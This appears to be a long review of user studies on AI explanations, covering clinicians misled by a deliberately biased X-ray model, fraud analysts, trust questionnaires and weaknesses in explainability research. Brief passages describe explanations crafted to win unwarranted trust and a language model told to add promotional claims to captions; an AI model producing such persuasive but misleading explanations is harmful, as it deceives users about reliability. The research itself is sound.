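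A developer can also give readers something outside the explanation to check it against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied how people rely on answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can use a source to look up a claim, and an inconsistency shows them that something is wrong even if they know nothing about the subject, as the contradictions did in the study of moral judgements.

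*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that shows the evidence for each claim in a language model's answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model significantly less with this display than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Several edited the answers very little, which the study links to time pressure. Evidence that takes too long to read may make people warier without changing what they do.

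A loan officer who reads a language model's reasoning can catch some errors but not others. If the reasoning puts repayments at 43% of the applicant's take-home pay, she can redo the sum from the payslips, and she will probably notice if the figure later changes to 34%. If it argues that the applicant seems unlikely to cope with the debt, she can judge only the quality of the argument, and a well-written one may persuade her even if it is wrong. If the branch manager's note caused the refusal and the reasoning leaves it out, she can't discover this by reading carefully. Someone would have to remove the note and run the model again.

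## Studies with professionals doing their own work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online. A radiologist knows far more about X-rays than they do, so she might dismiss an explanation that would persuade them, or learn more from a good one. Researchers have mostly tested professionals on past or simulated cases, which involve the kind of work they do every day but don't affect any patient or customer.

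### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

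Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so anyone who could interpret them could see the bias.

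Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows their accuracy with each model.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of them. That recovery was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have helped, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have made up less than two-thirds of the loss. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 1.5 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could also be due to chance.

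This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to realise that a model can read a patient's age from an X-ray and misuse it. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Training might therefore make the same heatmaps more useful, but the experiment did not test this.

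Random assignment let Jabbour and colleagues measure how the heatmaps affected the clinicians' answers, but not whether they harmed patients. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague before acting on a doubtful prediction.

### Annotations on brain scans

A study of brain scans had a more positive result. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

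Annotated advice made participants less likely to reject correct predictions. It also improved their diagnoses and raised their confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Since people can only reject advice they have received, the first result suggests that the annotations had an effect beyond that of the prediction alone.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from what is evidently the published version, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). With this advice, a reader who diagnosed 80% of scans correctly unaided would diagnose about 88% correctly. This figure compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so it includes the benefit of the prediction. It also excludes scans the AI got wrong. Correct annotated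 advice did not significantly shorten reading time.

One possible reason explanations helped here, but did not reveal the biased pneumonia model, is that an annotation on a brain scan shows where the bleeding is supposed to be, so a doctor can look there and check. Fok and Weld consider this kind of verification necessary. A heatmap over the bones may show that the prediction is worthless, but the clinician still has to diagnose the patient without the model's help. Annotations are probably less useful for confirming that a scan is clear, because the doctor would have to check everywhere else.

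Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans, so participants had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate model, accepting wrong advice could easily have been the larger problem.

*Calibrating Reliance* also reports that doctors made little use of good advice. In simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, participants diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points. They ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and ignoring correct advice was the more serious error.

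### How much expertise protects

Experts can also be badly misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further for inexperienced radiologists, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

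Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about experts. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 skin cases each from photographs. Every physician saw an AI model's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs or an explanation written by a language model.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Zewe says that clinicians did best with no explanation. But the 8.1-point gap was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction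 alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation.

Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians were right in only one case in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The study also found more "deferential" participants, meaning people who were right only when the AI was right, among medical students doing the same task than among physicians. This measure mixes reliance on AI with skill at diagnosis, because a physician who ignored the AI would also count as deferential if the few cases they could not diagnose were the ones it got wrong.

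Xu and colleagues also gave 623 lay people an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles. They started at 69.7% accuracy, high enough for wrong advice to cause a visible drop. Compared with their unaided answers, a prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. With a written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. Physicians did get one clear benefit from written explanations: their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

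Among physicians who saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the share of deferential participants increased most with written explanations, by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, although the order made no difference to final accuracy.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats of written explanation with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the results. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use routinely, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Plain steps had also worked best for the students who searched for planted errors in Lim and colleagues' experiment, so that laboratory result may carry over to experts.

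Two smaller studies measure the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that in one of them 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Only the increase from adding the prediction was significant. If the study had compared the heatmap condition only with unaided reading, the whole six-point gain would have seemed to come from the heatmap.

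In the other study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations affected the sonographers differently, and some did worse with them. A study of ten people can show that such differences occur, but not how common they are in the profession.

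### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Two experiments at an online retailer show how much the results can depend on the details of a professional's job. The retailer's model scores every order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review most of the others.

In the first experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts past orders to approve or decline. When the analysts saw the model's score as well as the order details, they were faster but much less accurate than with the details alone. Adding feature attributions recovered much of the lost accuracy.

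Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts in a more realistic setting (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). Half the orders in the first study were fraudulent, but in the second 15% were, which is the actual rate in the review band. The analysts could now escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers used 500 orders per condition and added two placebo explanations, one listing random features of the order and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in its timestamp.

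They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, because approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer much more than declining a legitimate one. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, the measure is

dollar regret = (3 × value of fraudulent orders approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

The 4 is the value of the order plus the customer's expected future business, which is worth three times the order. The 0.8 reflects a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing that future business (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 orders, two of them fraudulent, and makes two mistakes. Her accuracy is 80% whichever mistakes she makes, but her dollar regret is 5% if she declines two legitimate orders and about 19% if she approves both fraudulent ones.

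The decision times below include a penalty of ten minutes for each escalated order. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are feature attribution methods, like LIME.

| Shown with the order details | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
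| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce dollar regret. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, at ten minutes each. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed them down. Placebo explanations led to similar fraud decisions, even though the analysts rated the information in them as much worse.

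Participants did feel more confident with real explanations, giving the top confidence rating in 36% of decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Their escalation rate did not change significantly, so the extra confidence made little difference to what they did.

Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the study's analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, her dollar regret would be about 13%, higher than theirs in any condition.

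Several things changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which change reversed the conclusion. The new measure cannot be the only reason, because the effect of the score on plain accuracy reversed too. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be uncommon may judge poorly when half the orders are fraudulent.

The second experiment also has weaknesses. The same three analysts worked first with the order details, then with the score, then with each explanation in turn. They approved 72% of orders at the start and 86% in the condition with irrelevant features, which suggests that they became more lenient over time. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the drop in fraud caught, from 49.3% with the score alone to 38.4% with TreeSHAP, has a margin of error of about 16 points. The experiment found no benefit from these explanations but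 could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said that explanations had drawn their attention to parts of an order, but that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their past decisions. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews in which Dutch clinicians expressed a similar wish. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their own work, whereas AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

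### Matching papers to reviewers

Researchers can also design the extra information around the task instead of the model. Scientific conference organisers must find a suitable reviewer for each submitted paper. A program shortlists candidates by how closely their work resembles the paper, and a senior reviewer chooses among them under time pressure. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting parts of the candidates' documents would help.

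The experiment used a simpler substitute task, matching a summary to the right article, and its participants were not senior reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the program's scores, although most thought the highlights were helpful. In one example, SHAP did not visibly highlight a sentence about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

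A method designed for the task did better than the scores alone and the standard explanations. It highlighted sentences that resembled the summary, so participants could compare the two texts directly. The highlights show what the texts have in common, not what determined the score, so they don't explain the program. The experiment doesn't show whether senior reviewers would benefit, and Chen and Talwalkar planned more realistic tests.

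They also propose a cheaper check to run before a user study. A researcher trains a second model on everything a participant would see, including the explanation, and measures how well it predicts the right answer. If the explanation doesn't improve the second model's predictions, it may not help people much either. On the retailer's fraud data, this check agreed with the negative result from the analysts. But it measures only whether the explanation contains useful information, so it would not show whether people find the explanation confusing or too persuasive.

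### Evidence from systems in use

None of these experiments involved live decisions. The experiment with fraud analysts came closest, since they worked with real orders and the retailer's own model. But customers had placed those orders in 2019, so the retailer lost nothing if an analyst approved a fraudulent one.

Early evidence from companies came from interviews. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about 50 people at some 30 organisations. They found that most explanations were for engineers debugging models, rather than for the people the models affected. Such interviews can show who uses explanations and why, but not whether the explanations helped engineers find more faults.

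The more recent *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who use an AI tool to detect brain bleeds in their daily work. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression. The survey did not test explanations. Radiologists may also act differently from how they say they do when the AI disagrees with them, since those in Dratsch and colleagues' study often went along with wrong suggestions.

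Experiments can easily miss the problem of false alarms raised in these complaints. Suppose a tool detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. If a researcher assembles 1,000 scans, half of them with a bleed, 95% of the tool's 475 alarms will be correct. If only 20 of a hospital's 1,000 scans show a bleed, only 27% of its 67 alarms will be correct. A radiologist who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may look at the next annotation less carefully than a participant in an experiment would.

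The review that describes the neurosurgeons rates eight studies at low risk of bias, including some prospective deployments that examined live use. To isolate the effect of explanations, a retailer could show them for a random half of the orders its analysts review and compare losses between the two halves. Cardholders' complaints would reveal most of the fraudulent orders it approved, but it would rarely find out whether an order it declined was legitimate. A bank that ran the same test on loans would have the same problem, because applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay.

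## Surveys and self-reports of trust

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with its explanations, because a questionnaire gives a result the same day. By contrast, a bank that tests explanations on real loans may wait years to learn which decisions were right.

### What the questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust scale in 2000. They designed it for automated systems of any kind, not specifically for explanations, and built it from people's ratings of words related to trust and distrust. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7. Researchers usually reverse the scores for the five negative statements and average all 12, so a 6 for wariness counts as a 2. Researchers still use similar scales. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive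 and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, includes one with the statement "I can trust the system".

With Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 explanation satisfaction scale, people rate whether an explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. The last item describes calibrated trust, but agreement with it shows only that people believe they can judge when to trust the system.

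It is often unclear what a trust rating measures. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, found that only 35% of its studies defined trust, and that no two used the same definition. Ratings of different qualities also tend to rise and fall together. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people's trust in a prototype correlated at 0.71 with their ratings of how well it explained itself, and both ratings correlated at 0.67 with how practical people found the tool. Good explanations may have made people trust the prototype, but a general liking for it would also have raised all three ratings.

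### What clinicians and patients say they trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems. The descriptions varied in three facts about results, including accuracy, and five about how the system worked or fitted into the clinic, including whether it gave explanations. With the other facts held constant, the effect on trust (the coefficient) was 0.63 for explainability and 0.10 for stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) had about as much effect as explainability.

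These coefficients depend on how large a difference the descriptions presented. Telling clinicians that one system is 70% accurate and another 95% should affect their trust more than telling them 90% and 92%, and there is no natural way to match either gap to the gap between an explained and an unexplained system. Ríos-Díaz also calculates that the five facts about process made up 80.3% of the total size of all effects, though they would make up 62.5% if all eight effects were equal. On average, a fact about process had about 2.4 times as strong an effect as a fact about results.

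When people rate a system from a description, their ratings show what they look for before they have used it. Clinicians may read that a system is explainable or 90% accurate, but they don't have to make sense of its explanations or see it make a mistake about a patient. The results could help a hospital decide how to introduce a system, but they don't show that its explanations would help anyone, or that clinicians would still ignore accuracy after seeing its errors.

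Other surveys give accuracy more weight. In Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez's *Towards HCXAI*, 41 health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust in AI. Direct questions may prompt people to give the answer they think they should, but this can't fully explain the result, because accuracy also mattered most in a US survey that used described scenarios (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, 2026). According to NEJM Clinician, researchers asked 3,000 adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed their rash, and to say which of two versions of the visit inspired more trust. A clinician's presence also mattered. The survey described the AI's performance relative to clinicians, which may be easier to judge than a bare percentage, and patients may care about different things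 from staff.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

Explanations can also change what people intend to do about a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The results below are all on seven-point scales and come from ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

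| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release's title slightly overstates the result. The midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, so explanations moved people from distrusting the process to feeling roughly neutral about it, and on average people still leaned towards appealing.

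Whether fewer appeals are good depends on whether the rulings were correct. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them because the court made a mistake, and half of all losers would appeal without an explanation. If an explanation cuts that to 40% for everyone, it prevents 90 pointless appeals but also leaves ten more mistakes unchallenged. A better explanation would discourage appeals against the 900 correct rulings while helping the other 100 people spot the mistake, for example by revealing that the AI had used someone else's criminal record. The participants imagined only that they had lost, so their answers cannot show which of these effects a real explanation would have.

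The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people's sense that the court respected them. But an explanation can convey respect even if it misdescribes the AI. The study had no placebo group, so it can't separate the effects of an explanation's content and its courtesy.

### Captions for heatmaps and charts

Many people find heatmaps hard to read, so a developer might ask a language model to describe them in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this with 128 people and seven pictures of how a model behaved, including a heatmap of a circuit board and a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of dying. Each person rated every picture twice, once without a caption and once with a caption written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

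With captions, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 of the 128 people passed all attention checks, but their gains were about the same. Nearly all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) was statistically linked to the increase in self-reported understanding.

Truss and colleagues accept two possible explanations for this link. The captions may have helped people understand the pictures, or they may only have sounded logical enough to make people think they understood. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two because participants did not have to answer a question about a picture or spot a wrong prediction. People who rated the captions as more helpful did not show larger gains in felt understanding or trust.

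The captions also contained some promotional claims. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where it could, and the circuit-board caption included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That result gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they learned nothing about the heatmap. Of the seven pictures, the circuit board had the largest gain in felt understanding, at 0.53 points.

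### Preferences and what they miss

People in different roles may want different explanations. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. One plausible reason is that patients want to know what could have turned out differently, while doctors have to justify a diagnosis.

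However, lay people do not always like counterfactuals. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found them harder to understand and less detailed than a ranking of important features or a picture of the boundary between a model's answers. Their ratings were partly accurate, because they did understand more of what the other two explanations stated, but they were also misled more about what those explanations left out. The loan applicant would be misled in this way if she expected to win back all 14 points by clearing her debts.

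In preliminary results, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that people thought Shapley explanations, the type SHAP produces, told them how to change an outcome, but the study's tests did not support this. Counterfactuals helped people see what to change but made them worse at working out how the model would treat other cases. An applicant concerned only with her own case could reasonably accept that trade-off, but an engineer who has to understand the model's behavior more widely could not.

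### Testing ratings against decisions

The most direct way to test self-reports is to collect ratings and decisions from the same people. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did so in two online experiments about the fat content of meals. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food with explanations from a simulated AI. For half of the plates, the AI showed four plates it had identified as similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

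In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted whether the AI would say it exceeded a certain percentage. This simplified task, called forward simulation, requires people to study the explanation. In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation and both kinds of explanation. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

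| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Chose this AI as the more trustworthy | 58% | 42% |
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding for themselves** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chose this AI as the more trustworthy | 35% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

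People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Yet the people making their own decisions caught significantly more of the AI's errors with similar plates. A developer who had run only the prediction experiment would have picked the explanation that people making their own decisions liked less. The prediction scores also would not have shown that the two explanations differed in how well they exposed errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

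The ratings were still somewhat informative. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the preference for ingredient lists was not clearly a mistake. Based on the table, ingredient lists would do better overall if the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, although the three-point advantage behind that estimate could easily be chance. But the preference hid a weakness of ingredient lists that matters most when the AI is unreliable.

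Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. Participants in the first experiment rated ingredient lists as more demanding, and they could not avoid reading them. In the second, anyone who found a list tiresome could skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred similar plates, as people in the simplified task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, think-aloud studies may observe people who are more careful than the system's eventual users.

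Explanations can also be designed to win trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with explanations in several formats. They trusted highlighted text most and liked it best, but the study found no significant effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, though with so few clinicians it could have missed one. Students in a study by Lim and colleagues also favoured a format in which they missed many errors.

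### Feeling that one understands

Ratings of understanding can be too high because people overestimate how much they understand, a problem psychologists knew about before anyone applied it to AI. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how everyday things such as zips and bicycles work, but become much less confident when asked to explain them in detail. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

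Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar illusion with explainable AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the study's participants felt they understood the model after seeing explanations, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In Baer and colleagues' study, too, more than a third of participants with the least faithful heatmaps said they understood the AI, though they could barely predict its decisions. To get a more accurate rating of understanding, researchers could ask for it after people have tried to use what they learned, rather than straight after they read the explanation.

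People can also make better decisions without reporting that they understand an AI better. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 people received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Seeing how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while being told its overall accuracy did not. Those who saw the earlier cases did not report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have shown this benefit.

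### What people can report reliably

People are a much better source on whether they are comfortable with a system and what they still lack. If a loan officer finds the explanation screen confusing, she may stop opening it, and then the explanation's faithfulness won't affect her decisions. The health professionals in Cadena-Yanez and colleagues' study trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for clinical decisions, which suggests where hospital staff would accept it first. But people may not use what they say they will, so a hospital would have to check their answers against its records of use.

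Users' complaints can be more informative than their average ratings. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts commented on explanations of automated decisions under the GDPR. One called a SHAP chart "too difficult for me", two thought such charts could mislead, and one asked for written text or examples. From a mean satisfaction score, the designers could have learned that something was wrong, but not that they should replace the chart with words. One expert thought customers could use the chart to contest a decision even if they didn't understand the chart, because it showed them where to inquire further.

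Mingels and Penders reanalysed interviews with Dutch clinicians. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with an AI system's errors. Changing the system's explanations would not provide that support, and a clinician who rightly doubts a prediction may still not know whom to tell.

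## Reviews of the literature and the design of a sound user study

Most researchers who propose an explanation method never test it on people. Estimates of the share of papers that report such a test range from under 1% to more than a quarter, mainly because reviewers search for different things and count them differently.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

The lowest estimate comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). With a librarian's help, the team searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with a term such as "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title or abstract. A second search kept only the 253 papers in which a word for a person, such as "human" or "user", came just before a word for a test, such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".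 Three researchers scored each one, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. The team had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The second search did not include the word "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study" or "participants". The abstract of Baer and colleagues' experiment uses both terms and would not have matched. Suh and colleagues scored only the 253 papers that matched and in effect counted the other 18,001 as untested. They reply that even if the true number were ten times higher, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people, but the factor of ten is a guess. They could have estimated the number by reading a random 300 of the unmatched papers. If 15 of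 those contained a user study, about 900 of the 18,001 probably would.

Suh and colleagues also found that 109 of the 237 papers, or 46%, contained no human evaluation, although their abstracts seemed to refer to one. Some used data from people only to train a model. Others compared explanations with labels people had written earlier, or claimed that the method was explainable by design and needed no test.

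For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With an error rate of around 12%, the 11% figure for user studies could easily be several points off.

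For *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 publications from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to scans such as mammograms or CT images. They found no validation of the explanation in 178 of them (48%). Among the other 193 publications, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 on a mixture of methods, 10 on computed scores and 8 on clinical knowledge, with some overlap.

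| Review | Papers | How the reviewers looked for tests with people | Share with such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | Keywords in the title or abstract, then reading | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | Questions answered by a language model | 11% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | Reading the full text | At least 28%, including expert opinion |

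The 28% includes both experts who looked at some heatmaps and users in an experiment, so it is not comparable with the other two figures. A radiologist who confirms that a heatmap covers the tumour has judged its plausibility, not its faithfulness or usefulness.

The last two reviews also suggest that machine-learning and cancer-imaging researchers neglect different kinds of evaluation. Machine-learning researchers test faithfulness about five times as often as they run user studies. Cancer-imaging researchers more often ask experts and seldom report computed scores, although some of the 74 mixed evaluations may have included them.

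### Common weaknesses of user studies

A user study may still provide little evidence about whether a paper's explanations help. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. They report that most of these studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, and a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also bear little resemblance to how the explanations would be used in practice, and by whom.

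Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several involved only two or three experts. Many researchers just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that had obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors. The 2025 survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* also reports that researchers often omit participants' familiarity with AI, describe their procedures unclearly or do not specify what they measured.

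Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. They found that 88.2% gave no reason for their number of participants, even though Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies. Of the 152 studies meant to test only lay users, 70.4% gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, although people who know machine learning may already be used to reading heatmaps.

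Peters and Carman also judged that 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions that were too general, but their criterion was strict. A paper counted as too general if it had one sentence such as "people prefer" these explanations, while "participants preferred" them would have passed. Some of these papers may only have been loosely worded. Peters and Carman found no evidence that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples (*p* = 0.061). But when they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed, the studies with broader conclusions did have larger samples (*p* = 0.027), so this part of their criticism is weaker.

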